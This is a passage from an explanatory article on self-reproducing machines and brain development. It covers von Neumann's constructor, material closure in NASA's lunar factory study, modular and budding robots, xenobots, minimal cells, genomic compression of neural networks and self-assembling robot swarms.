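The offspring has all four parts, so it can reproduce in the same way. The order of the first two steps doesn't matter. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a version in which B makes its copies first and A then works from one of them.

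The regress ends because D includes instructions for building a copier that can copy anything, including D, so D doesn't need to contain a description of itself. In the architect's case, the blueprint would include plans for a photocopier. Once the builders had finished the new studio, they would use the photocopier to copy the blueprint and leave the copy there.

Cells use DNA in the same two ways. To make a protein, a cell reads a gene by transcribing it into RNA, which molecular machines called ribosomes translate into a chain of amino acids. Before a cell divides, enzymes copy all of its DNA letter by letter, whatever the letters mean. This copying, called DNA replication, is the counterpart of B. Von Neumann separated the two jobs before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Scientific American matches his two uses to transcription and translation, but both are steps in reading a gene.

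Keeping the description separate also makes evolution possible. The offspring inherits accidental changes to D but not damage to the parent's body, such as a bent arm, because A builds the offspring from D. A change to the description of A, B or C will often leave the offspring unable to reproduce. But if the machine also carries extra equipment, a change to the description of that equipment can be inherited and may be an improvement. Von Neumann cared about this because machines normally make things simpler than themselves. He thought there was a critical size above which a machine could make others at least as complex as itself, though he never defined complexity precisely.

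Von Neumann worked the design out in detail for a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Each square had 29 possible states, and a signal could turn an empty square into a working part. He therefore showed that self-reproduction is logically consistent, but his proof leaves out the supply of materials and energy, which is most of the problem for an engineer.

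### Why self-reproduction is hard to define

It is hard to define self-reproduction in a way that excludes processes few people would call by that name and still includes von Neumann's machine. Examples of such processes are dye spreading through water, a crystal growing in a solution, and a photocopier copying a page.

Von Neumann's design can do far more than dye because his machine can carry out any computation and build anything its parts allow. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves that a world can run a universal computer and still be unable to contain self-reproducing machines. Its example is a row of squares along which computing heads move, reading and writing as they go. Each head marks the squares it leaves with an arrow. A head stops for good if it comes close to another head or reaches a square that another head has marked.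 One head alone can perform any computation, but no head can pass information to another, so none can produce a working copy.

Any general-purpose computer can run a program that prints its own source code, using a trick much like von Neumann's. But Cotler and colleagues showed that a system can have all the computing power it needs to reproduce and still be unable to do so.

They also propose that, at minimum, a self-reproducing pattern must change over time and give rise to unlimited copies that go through the same changes. This excludes a static stain. Meeting this requirement doesn't establish whether the pattern or its surroundings did the copying, and they don't present it as a complete definition.

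Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, addresses that question by testing whether an object's offspring inherit a small change made to it. If they do, the change was in the object's code; if they don't, it was in the machine, which each generation rebuilds from the code. An object counts as a self-reproducer only if it multiplies, its code specifies its machine, and removing the machine stops the copying.

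A page in a photocopier fails this test. A smudge on the page appears on every copy, so the page has something like a code, but the text doesn't specify how to build the photocopier. A crystal also fails, because it has no separate code that specifies a machine. Von Neumann's constructor and copier each fail on their own. The constructor can build another constructor if given the right description, but the new one has no description to work from. The copier can duplicate any description but can't make another copier.

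Doubrovinski proves, in an abstract model, that watching a process isn't always enough to distinguish a machine built from its description from one that its surroundings copied directly, so sometimes someone has to intervene in the process to tell. The definition provably excludes trivial cases, such as a world where each filled square fills its neighbours. But the claim that it includes von Neumann's machine, the standard example, depends on assumptions that Doubrovinski states without proving. The definition may also exclude too much. Scientific American describes small patterns, found by an automated search, that replicate without any identifiable description of themselves. The first replicating molecules on Earth may have replicated this way too.

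Another difficulty is that everything that reproduces depends on its surroundings. NASA's team pointed out that reproduction would be very simple for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. According to *More Recent Developments*, a history of the subject since the 1960s, the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called everything a replicator needs from outside its *Rahmen*, or frame. The larger the frame, the less the machine does for itself. A list of what people supplied is therefore more useful to an engineer than an argument about whether a machine "really" reproduced.

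### What 96 per cent closure leaves out

Closure measures that dependence. Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that mined its own metal and made its own electricity, but took orders from operators on Earth, would have high closure of matter and energy but low closure of information. *The Next Evolution* also distinguishes the ability to make every part from the ability to gather every raw material. It treats the first as unsolved for physical machines in general, and full closure of materials as a remote prospect.

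Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible. Those studies concerned factories that did not reproduce, so the figures are only a rough guide. At 96 per cent closure, a 100-tonne factory would need 4 tonnes of imported parts for each copy. Imports would grow in proportion to the mass produced, so a million tonnes of offspring would need 40,000 tonnes of imported parts, or 100,000 tonnes at 90 per cent closure.

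Imports also limit growth. If suppliers can deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, a system with 96 per cent closure can add at most 25,000 tonnes a year, however quickly its machines work. Once it reached that limit, it would grow by a constant amount each year instead of exponentially.

Computer chips are usually among the imports, along with ball bearings and precision instruments. Chips weigh so little that importing them barely reduces closure when it is measured by mass, but a factory can't control anything without them. As *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains, full closure means making every component and every tool that makes the components, including the tools' own components.

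Freitas and Zachary give a condition for whether the list ever ends. Suppose a factory starts with *n* kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of *r* new kinds. Those new kinds require others in turn. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

*n* + *nr* + *nr*² + … = *n* / (1 − *r*)

A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds ends up with 2,000 if *r* is 0.5, 10,000 if it is 0.9, and 100,000 if it is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Some list does end, because people and machines together make everything that the world's industry uses. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient collection of machines could be.

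Raw materials raise a similar problem. For each chemical element, the amount of soil a factory must process per kilogram of machine is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the machine, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. NASA gives lunar soil 14.4 parts per million of copper and assumes that a factory can extract 93 per cent of it. A machine that was 1 per cent copper would therefore need

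0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144) = about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine

If the machine were 1 per cent aluminium instead, it would need only 0.16 kilograms of soil, because aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil. Aluminium wire would therefore be the sensible choice.

NASA's factory design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram built to supply all its own materials (full closure). American industry's mix of 84 elements needed 2,984 kilograms. But both could exceed 90 per cent closure with at most 14 kilograms. NASA's team concluded that importing the last 5 or 10 per cent might be cheaper, which is good advice wherever a supplier is available.

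### Ten thousand steps without a mistake

A machine that can make all its parts still has to put them together correctly. If building a copy takes 10,000 steps and each succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, the chance of a flawless copy is

0.9999^10,000 = 0.37

or 37 per cent. With a million steps at the same success rate, the chance is practically zero.

If any flaw prevents a machine from reproducing, each parent must make an average of 2.7 copies to replace itself. If parents wear out after making two copies, each generation has about three-quarters as many working machines as the last, and the line eventually dies out.

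To make 99 per cent of copies flawless, a machine could work a hundred times more accurately or check its work. If it inspects every step and corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, only one step in a million is left wrong, which is enough. Checking is usually more practical, but the inspection equipment adds parts that the machine must also copy.

Cells rely heavily on error checking. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the enzymes that copy DNA would get about one letter in 100,000 wrong without correction, or about 46 errors in each copy of the 4.6-million-letter genome. Proofreading and repair cut the rate to roughly one in ten billion, or one error in about 2,000 copies of the genome. Such accuracy matters more for the description than for the rest of the cell, because descendants inherit its errors.

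Engineers can already store D as a digital file and use error-correcting codes to copy it as accurately as they like. Nobody has comparable protection against errors in the physical assembly.

### Robots made from ready-made modules

The oldest physical replicators are the plywood blocks that the geneticist Lionel Penrose built with his son Roger in the 1950s. The blocks came in two shapes and sat in a narrow track. Loose blocks stayed separate when the track was shaken sideways, but if someone added a hooked pair, the shaking made it tilt its neighbours so that they hooked together in the same arrangement. Copying continued until the blocks ran out.

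Later versions of Penrose's blocks could copy chains of any length, so they could carry any amount of information. But the rules for using that information were built into the shapes of the blocks. In von Neumann's design, the description includes the equipment that interprets it, so that equipment could evolve too. Penrose's blocks could go through many generations without steering, but they relied for nearly everything else on the person who cut the wood and shook the track.

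Two groups published electronic versions in 2005. At MIT, Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson floated small tiles, each with a latch and a simple processor, on a table that blew air upwards. The tiles drifted at random, and when one bumped into a string of five, it stuck if it matched the next position and let go if it did not. This produced a second string with the same sequence, which could serve as a pattern for more. The system needed no operator and is one of the few physical replicators with error correction. But each tile was far more complicated than the five-symbol sequence it helped to copy.

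At Cornell University, Hod Lipson's group built robots from cubes about 10 centimetres wide. Each cube could swivel along a diagonal cut and grip its neighbours with electromagnets. A stack of four built another stack by bending over to place cubes on the table and picking up more from two feeding points that people kept stocked. Once the new stack was tall enough, it helped finish itself. The whole process took about two and a half minutes. Nobody steered the robot, but the table supplied the power, the cubes had to be in exactly the right places, and each cube already contained its motor and processor.

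Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group removed the need for those fixed positions but relied on human control. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes battery-powered bars that weigh 280 grams, lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres, and have magnets at the ends that let them join at many angles. Six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In other tests, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it, and one robot helped a flat arrangement of bars become a tetrahedron.

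This is growth, repair and assistance, but not a full cycle of reproduction. Wyder and colleagues call growth "metabolism" when the robot receives only energy and robot parts, and no physical help except from robots made of the same parts. Both conditions allow an operator at a keyboard, and one controlled the bars in every physical test, so the robots had almost no closure of information. The team also found the ledge by trial and error in simulation and built it into the test track, along with an obstacle for the robot to lean on.

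In October 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, came closer to reproduction in *Robotic Budding*. Their module consists of two hinged triangular segments with motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets. Three modules make a robot they call a trilobite, and five make a seal. A person steered each parent robot with forward, left and right commands until it had picked up as many spare modules as it contained. The spare modules folded into the parent's shape while still attached, and a programmed sequence of movements then pulled the two robots apart.

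Each kind of robot did this successfully once. The new seal could turn on command, but nobody tested whether either offspring could become a parent, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This matters because a machine has self-reproduced, in the sense used here, only if its offspring can also reproduce. The parent also didn't create or copy the instructions for its offspring, because the spare modules came with their software installed. An operator decided which module to collect next, though Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the operator with automatic control.

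### Machines that make some of their parts

RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, had much higher closure of parts. It could print about half of its parts from plastic filament, not counting nuts and bolts. In 2008 a person assembled the first "child" from parts another RepRap had printed, and within minutes the child printed a part for a "grandchild". People have since built many generations of these printers. But the motors, electronics and metal rods still come from ordinary factories, and the printer can't put itself together.

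Gershenfeld's group at MIT is trying to make closure easier by using fewer kinds of parts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Neil Gershenfeld*, he compares his assembly robots to ribosomes. One ribosome adds only about one molecule a second, but ribosomes make ribosomes, and trillions of them can make an elephant. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues) describes a system in which robots use simple blocks to build structures, more robots or larger robots. The group used simulations to test whether this would make large construction jobs more efficient. Gershenfeld told MIT News in 2022 that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

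A related proposal reduces a robot to thirteen kinds of part. Some of these are electronic, though, and an assembler that joins finished circuit blocks does not reproduce the chips inside them. Zuse had a similar idea and began building an assembly machine from standard modules, but abandoned it in 1974.

NASA's 1980 study planned for much higher closure than any of these projects has achieved. Its lunar factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would melt soil into a floor, then dig up more soil and deliver it to a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the plant's products into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Each year the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components. Nobody built the factory, and Freitas and Zachary, who took part in the study, described their figures as crude estimates.

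The study also listed milestones in which a system would duplicate itself first from ready-made parts, later from feedstock such as refined metal, and then from raw materials. Lipson's cubes met the first milestone for a very simple robot. More than twenty years later, no machine has duplicated itself from feedstock. RepRap is about halfway to that milestone by number of parts, if a person does the assembly.

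### Frog cells and the smallest genome

Living material does much better, mostly because the cells can already do the hard parts. In 2021 researchers at the University of Vermont, Tufts University and Harvard's Wyss Institute reported that xenobots, small clusters of frog cells, could make more of themselves. Brown, in *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, calls this an entirely new form of biological reproduction. The clusters swam around a dish of loose stem cells and pushed them into piles. Over several days, the larger piles developed into new clusters that could also swim and gather cells.

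Round xenobots reproduced for at most two generations. A computer search found that a C shape would gather cells better, and xenobots of that shape reproduced for up to four generations before the offspring became too small. No one steered them, but people had to take the loose cells from frog embryos and put them in the dish, and the parents made none of those cells. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Sam Kriegman describes the method as "combining and sculpting the right material into the right shape". That description is accurate, and it also explains why we can learn little from xenobots about how to make such material.

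A bacterium is a much better example of von Neumann's design. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced a bacterial genome to 473 genes, fewer than in any other organism known to grow on its own in a laboratory. The cell divides about every three hours. Its genome has about 531,000 letters at two bits each, so the whole description is about 130 kilobytes. Freitas and Zachary estimated 272 billion bits for NASA's lunar seed, roughly 250,000 times as many.

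The comparison puts the lunar factory at a disadvantage, because its designers would have to specify many things that chemistry determines in a cell. A gene gives only the order of a protein's amino acids, and the chain then folds largely by itself. But the comparison shows how much shorter a description can be when the parts assemble themselves.

The minimal cell builds its own enzymes, ribosomes and membrane, and each daughter cell can do the same for as long as food lasts. Its closure is still incomplete, because it needs a rich broth that supplies amino acids, fats and the building blocks of DNA. Unlike the robots, however, the cell imports only things far simpler than what it makes. A robot that picks up a motorised module imports nearly all of its complexity.

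The team made the genome chemically and put it into an existing bacterium of a related species, whose machinery read it, so they did not build the cell from scratch either. In von Neumann's terms, they made a new D and used the bacterium's existing A, B and C. Over later generations, the cells replaced the original machinery with machinery built from the new genome. Nobody has done anything comparable for a robot, since no robot can build its body from a file.

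| System | What people supplied | Control | Generations shown | Closure of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | Cut blocks, shaking | None needed | Many | None |
| MIT strings, 2005 | Electronic tiles, air table | Automatic | Copies can act as patterns | None |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Motorised cubes, power | Automatic | One | None |
| RepRap, 2008 | Motors, electronics, metal, plastic | People assemble it | Many | About half |
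| MIT assemblers, 2022 | Building blocks | Not yet fully autonomous | No autonomous cycle | None |
| Robot metabolism, 2024 | Complete robotic bars | Person steers | Growth only | None |
| Robotic Budding, 2026 | Complete robotic modules | Person steers | One | None |
| NASA's factory | Seed and some imports | Automatic in the plan | Never built | 90 per cent or more in the plan |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Living frog cells | Automatic | Up to four | None |
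| Minimal cell, 2016 | Nutrients, and a host cell at the start | Automatic | No known limit | All its proteins and ribosomes |

### Reproducing machines or ordinary factories

Device parity requires parts that are cheap to make, but the parts don't have to reproduce. Neurons don't reproduce either. They come from dividing precursor cells, and once mature, they normally never divide again. A body makes its parts through reproduction, but engineers can use a different method if it makes equally good parts at a similar cost.

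Chip factories already mass-produce simple parts, printing memory cells by the billion. They don't need full closure because they can buy what they don't make. NASA's team described an industrialised nation as a self-replicating "organism" of people and machines, and thought a fully autonomous system would be useful mainly in places without enough workers. The case for building one is therefore much stronger on the Moon than for making brain-like devices on Earth.

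Partial automation can bring much of the saving. Freitas and Zachary describe a factory that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned in 1980, where robots would make other robots. The company expected 200 people to produce within five years what would normally take more than 2,000. Such a factory lowers the cost of the next one even though people still run it and suppliers still deliver its chips.

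Self-reproduction would be much more valuable if printing could not make the connections and machines had to place them one at a time. An assembler that placed one synapse a second, the speed of Gershenfeld's ribosome, would need about three million years to place 10^14 of them. Finishing in a day would take more than a billion assemblers. Having assemblers make more assemblers would be an obvious way to get that many, though an ordinary factory might also be able to print them.

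Wilczek's case for self-reproduction therefore depends on the limits of printing. Even if printing is inadequate, assemblers or living cells that multiply would not be enough, because each neuron also has to connect to the right few thousand others.

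## What developmental biology offers to builders of machines

The genome supplies rules for growing a brain, not a drawing of the finished circuit. Each cell follows these rules according to its position and history, and the wiring results from billions of cells doing so at once. Wilczek counts this kind of growth among the main things engineers lack. It might help them connect parts into circuits, a problem that a supply of cheap parts doesn't solve.

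### From one cell to a wired brain

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome, and cells differ because they use different genes. A gene becomes active when certain proteins attach to the DNA near it. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, compares the genome to a book that nobody can just open at page 255. He explains in a podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, 2022) that reaching a given passage may take an unlikely combination of about 30 proteins in the same cell. Other genes encode those proteins, so each round of gene activity supplies proteins that the next round needs.

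A cell's position matters as well. Some cells release molecules called morphogens, which become scarcer with distance. In the simplest model, the concentration at a distance *x* from the source is

*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−*x*/*L*)

where *C*₀ is the concentration at the source and *L* sets how quickly it falls. Suppose *L* is 100 micrometres. Cells become one type where the concentration is above half of *C*₀, another type where it is between a half and a tenth, and a third type where it is lower still. The boundaries then lie 69 and 230 micrometres from the source. One chemical has divided the tissue into three regions, although each cell responds only to the concentration around it.

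Neurons come from dividing cells that line a fluid-filled tube in the embryo. In the cortex, most new neurons climb along supporting cells, pass the neurons that arrived earlier, and settle further out. Each neuron then extends an axon, whose moving tip, the growth cone, turns towards some molecules and away from others. An axon can cover a long distance this way by following one local signal after another.

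The first connections are too numerous and too imprecise, and electrical activity helps correct them. In a newborn mouse, several axons contact each muscle fibre and compete over about two weeks until only one remains. In the human cortex, the number of synapses rises well above the adult level in early childhood and then falls for years.

### A genome too small for a wiring list

Repeated division quickly provides enough cells, but it doesn't connect them to one another. At one division a day, a single cell's descendants would outnumber the brain's neurons after 37 doublings, or about five weeks.

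The human genome has 3.1 billion base pairs, and each can take one of four forms, which is two bits:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = about 6 × 10^9 bits

A list of the brain's connections needs about 36 bits to identify the target of each one. Even at the lowest estimate of the number of synapses, that comes to

10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits

The list is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome described nothing else. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) makes almost the same calculation and estimates a shortfall of at least six orders of magnitude. That is slightly too high for 10^14 synapses, but the genome would be too small to hold the list even if the estimate were off by much more.

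Very small brains are an exception. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. At nine bits per target, a full list of connections takes 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. So the genome has room for a list, though that doesn't prove it contains one.

A list can also be longer than the shortest instructions for producing what it describes. Zador's example is the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which can wire a grid of any size. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that generates something its Kolmogorov complexity. In *A Theory of Natural Intelligence*, von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe (2022) argue that the brain's Kolmogorov complexity must be low. They count learned information as well as inherited information, but long-term memory gains only an estimated one or two bits a second, or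 a few gigabits in a lifetime. They conclude that regular structure must account for the rest of the wiring.

Chance could also account for much of the detail in the wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) mentions rules such as connecting each neuron to about a tenth of its neighbours. Such a rule leaves the exact partners to chance, but a complete list of connections would have to record them all. If many of those details don't matter, engineers have an easier job than the figure of 3.6 × 10^15 bits suggests, because they only need to get the statistics of the wiring right.

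### Whether growth can be skipped

Hiesinger thinks the only way to get a brain's wiring is to "let it grow." He argues that the genome holds little information, and that far more appears as cells use time and energy to follow its rules. Nobody can predict the end point from the rules without running the process. He objects that most artificial networks start from nearly random connections and leave everything else to learning. He says even a monarch butterfly, which weighs about half a gram, can do more than anyone has trained such a network to do.

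Since there is no shortcut, someone has to run the process once. But not every machine has to go through it, because a computer can store the result.

Zador draws a different lesson from the same arithmetic. A genome too small to list every connection can store only rules that apply widely, such as a basic circuit that repeats across the cortex, and he expects such rules to work in new situations too. He suspects that the human genome's small size is an advantage, because genomes can grow much larger, and the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive, so its genome doesn't hold 40 times as much information. His evidence that genes can specify complicated behaviour is stronger. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

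Von der Malsburg and colleagues emphasise neural activity more. In the process they call network self-organisation, spontaneous signals pass through a rough set of early connections and strengthen some of them. The altered network then produces different signals, and the cycle repeats until the connections settle. Their main example is the path from the eye to the brain. Axons arrive from the retina in more or less random order, then rearrange themselves so that neighbouring points in the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain. Neighbouring retinal cells tend to fire together, so the timing of their signals can show which axons belong side by side.

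They propose that the same process wires the whole brain once genes have laid out a coarse structure. That structure may account for more of the wiring than they suggest. Chemical gradients also guide axons from the retina, and *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers blocked all neural activity in developing fish. As soon as activity returned, the fish could swim and respond properly to what they saw.

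In *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design*, Gershenfeld (2019) proposes that engineers store designs the way a genome does. A genome holds a developmental program, and a hand gets five fingers when that program runs, though no part of the genome records the number. He says that almost any change to a genome is "inconsequential or fatal", but that rearranging the genes that lay out the body can produce something useful, such as a flipper instead of a wing. He would therefore search among developmental programs instead of adjusting billions of details. A designer could do this entirely on a computer and send the chosen design to an ordinary factory, so his proposal doesn't depend on machines that grow.

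*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) lists growth by self-assembly of active parts among five principles for intelligent machines. The others are autonomy, continual rebuilding of abilities, use of physical constraints, and signalling at every level. The paper describes the newt's kidney tubules, which normally have eight to ten cells around each channel. If researchers enlarge the cells by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells form the same structure. When the cells are enormous, a single one bends to enclose the channel. A chip layout could not adapt this way to transistors of the wrong size. But Pezzulo and Levin argue from examples and don't test whether a machine built on these principles would be more capable. Levin's laboratory also has a research agreement with a company that hopes to work in biologically inspired AI.

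### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador's group has tested whether short rules can produce a network that works before it learns anything. Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a much larger network that performs a task. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. For every connection, the small network takes the labels of the two neurons and outputs the connection's strength, much as molecules on the surfaces of two cells can affect whether they connect.

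The team trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce its weights. They rebuilt the large network from the small one's output and repeated the cycle, 500 times for handwritten digits.

| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94 per cent, against 98 for a fully trained network |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79 per cent |
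| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76 per cent, against 89 fully trained |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on the digits and photographs. In the first row, fewer than 2,000 numbers generated 636,010 weights. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the rules had captured their arrangement and not just their range.

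The evidence that compression makes a network more general is mixed. Rules from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. Rules from the photographs helped a network learn house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, while using 92 times fewer values. Simulated cheetahs with uncompressed networks often learned to slide on their backs or tumble on their heads, which earned points but failed when the team made gravity 50 per cent stronger. Those with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster. On the photographs, however, compression gave networks only a head start, after which they improved at the usual rate.

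Alexei Koulakov, who worked on the study, estimates in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* that the human genome achieves 400,000-fold compression. That is more than a hundred times the best figure in the table, which is for a simple game. The method also doesn't avoid the work of finding a solution, because the small network learned its rules from a large network that the team was training in the ordinary way. *The Genomic Code* (2024) makes the related point that each animal inherits a compressed model because evolution has already encoded it.

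Compression can make a network more robust as well as smaller. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from a chain of identical modules and used a small network to generate the connections between them. One task was to read a stream of zeros and ones and report whether the last n digits added up to an odd or an even number, for every n up to 40. With 80 neurons per module, the chain has 38 links of 6,400 connections, or 243,200 in all. Direct training adjusts each of them, while the small network has far fewer numbers to adjust, and their count barely grows as the task gets harder. In modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections also withstood random changes better than directly trained ones. Both tasks in the study tested only short-term memory.

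### Pictures that regrow and robots that form shapes

Other researchers have made parts that build a structure by responding only to their neighbours. A popular method is the neural cellular automaton, which Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced in 2020. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) explains how it works. The grid is like the one in von Neumann's cellular automaton, but each square holds several numbers, some hidden, and the same small neural network updates the numbers in every square. To train the network, researchers start with one live square, run the network for dozens to thousands of steps, compare the result with a target picture and adjust the network's parameters.

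With about 8,000 parameters, such a network can grow a picture of a lizard from one square and regrow parts that someone erases. Some patterns could regrow parts without being trained to. Mordvintsev deliberately damaged others during training, which sometimes had odd results, such as animals with three eyes. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that repair becomes less reliable as the damaged area grows. The lizard has no working parts, and its designers had to supply the finished picture in advance. The AI researcher Ken Stanley points out that evolution never had such a target.

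Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, ran the same kind of program on physical cubes. People stacked up to 197 cubes into a plane, a guitar, a boat or a table, and each cube exchanged signals only with the cubes it touched. In all three trials of each shape, every cube classified the shape correctly within about 70 seconds. Some of the signals formed gradients across the object, much as morphogens do in an embryo, although nobody had programmed them to. The cubes misclassified a smaller table as a chair, and one failed cube in the guitar's neck could stop signals passing between the two halves of the object. In simulation, a related program located missing neighbours with more than 90 per cent accuracy. But the cubes can't move or divide, so people have to build and repair the objects.

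Robots that move can at least arrange themselves. Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal (2014), in *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm*, used 1,024 robots, each a few centimetres across. According to the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm*, a person sent them the shape, such as a star or the letter K, by infrared light. Each robot calculated whether it was inside the shape, and the swarm took about 12 hours to form it, as Scientific American's *1,000-Robot Swarm Created by Researchers* reports. The swarm was much larger than earlier ones, which had about 50 robots, but its robots were following a plan of the final shape, which cells don't have.

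A later swarm of 300 robots worked without such a plan. Each robot kept a number representing a morphogen level and broadcast it to others within 10 centimetres, according to CWI, a Dutch research institute. The levels interacted by rules based on Alan Turing's theory of how chemicals form patterns. Spots with high levels appeared, and robots moved so that arms grew out of the swarm. *Toward controllable morphogenesis in large robot swarms* describes a version with three adjustable parameters and reports that in real tests the swarm regrew missing parts. The parameters influence the general shape but don't fix each robot's place, which would be a serious limitation in a circuit.

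In *Distributed Swarm Morphogenesis with Neural Cellular Automata*, Verma, Tzes and Ferrante (2026) tried to combine local growth with a precise result. They trained a separate automaton for each shape. Robots already in place used it to identify free sites next to them, and loose robots moved into those sites. For a tree made by 250 simulated robots, a standard automaton scored 0.583, where 1 means the occupied sites match the target exactly. It fell short because it had learned to grow the whole shape at once, but the robots arrived gradually. Training on half-built trees raised the score to 0.764, and penalising sites outside the tree raised it to 0.988. The physical test used eight small quadrotors, which got their positions from external tracking and a central computer.

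The time to form a shape grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. If the 1,024-robot swarm scaled the same way, arranging 86 billion robots would take more than 100,000 years. An embryo grows much faster because cells divide throughout the tissue instead of arriving from elsewhere.

### Networks grown in simulation

Attempts to grow wiring are far smaller. *Structure as Computation* (2026) simulates development from one stem cell, using rules taken from gene activity in mouse cortex. The simulated cells divide, migrate, specialise and form synapses. Of the 5,000 cells produced, only 85 become mature neurons. The resulting network learned visual tasks quickly with ordinary training, which suggests that the rules produced a useful starting structure. *MorphoNAS* (2025) also starts from one cell and uses simulated morphogens to guide growth. In its example, a 10-by-10 grid has 10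 neurons and 36 connections after 200 steps.

*FlowGenesis* (2026) reviews related methods that add or remove neurons according to local rules or measures of activity. All of them change networks in software and leave the processor unchanged, so builders can learn something from these experiments about how to find good wiring, but almost nothing about how to make a physical connection.

### What a cell has that a robot lacks

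A cell draws energy from its surroundings, makes most of its own parts and has sensors for many chemicals, all within some tens of micrometres. Rules for growth can be short because they only have to direct machinery the cell already has. The robots in the thousand-robot swarm needed people to charge them on a rack, and Rubenstein herded them with a long stick, according to Popular Science's *1,024 Robots Self-Assemble Into Any Shape You Want*. They also came with motors and processors already built.

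Silicon parts can't divide or move. An axon lengthens by adding material at its tip, while a chip's wires are fixed when it is made. Engineers can use switches to imitate the growth and pruning of connections, but every wire a switch might select has to be there from the start. When the BrainScaleS designers left out most of the possible switches, networks lost connections.

Rules for growth are also hard to design. In the morphogen example, doubling the concentration at the source moves both boundaries outwards by 69 micrometres. The region nearest the source doubles in width, the next keeps its width, and the third narrows by 69 micrometres. Every later step that depends on those regions then starts from different positions. A designer may be unable to fix one misplaced connection without disturbing thousands of others.

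Evolution dealt with this by trial and error, on what Zador estimates were quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers have a faster method, backpropagation, which can calculate how to adjust every parameter at once. But backpropagation needs a mathematical model of the growth process in which small changes have smooth effects. The tree that scored 0.583 shows what can go wrong when that model leaves out something as simple as robots arriving late. A model of growing wires would have to include far more, such as friction, leaks and variation between parts.

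### Copying the finished brain

Engineers may not need any of this, because they can copy a finished design. An animal can't pass its adult wiring to its offspring, so every generation has to grow a brain from a genome. Zador notes that engineers who reuse a network usually transfer all or most of its connections, while animals transfer only what fits in the genome. Even the full list of 3.6 × 10^15 bits would take ten hours to send over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second.

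Hiesinger accepts part of this, saying that growing networks from a genome and selecting the best over many generations takes even more time and energy than training one, and that once a network has learned a task, people can simply deploy it. His case for growth rests on broader intelligence rather than single tasks. That case has weakened since 2022, because language models that never went through a developmental process now converse, write programs and prove theorems. These abilities also weaken Zador's 2019 claim that AI could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning, and they suggest that development is optional for functional parity.

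Copying can transfer data from one machine to another, but device parity also requires 10^14 physical connections, which have to be built. The case for growing them, like the case for self-reproduction, depends on the limits of printing.

Engineers could also borrow only the last stage of development, in which activity adjusts existing connections. A memristor chip could start with printed wiring and copied weights, then use its own activity to correct for its particular faults. This requires plasticity but no cell division, migration or wire growth. The memristor arrays described earlier already do something similar on a small scale.

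### A block that wires itself

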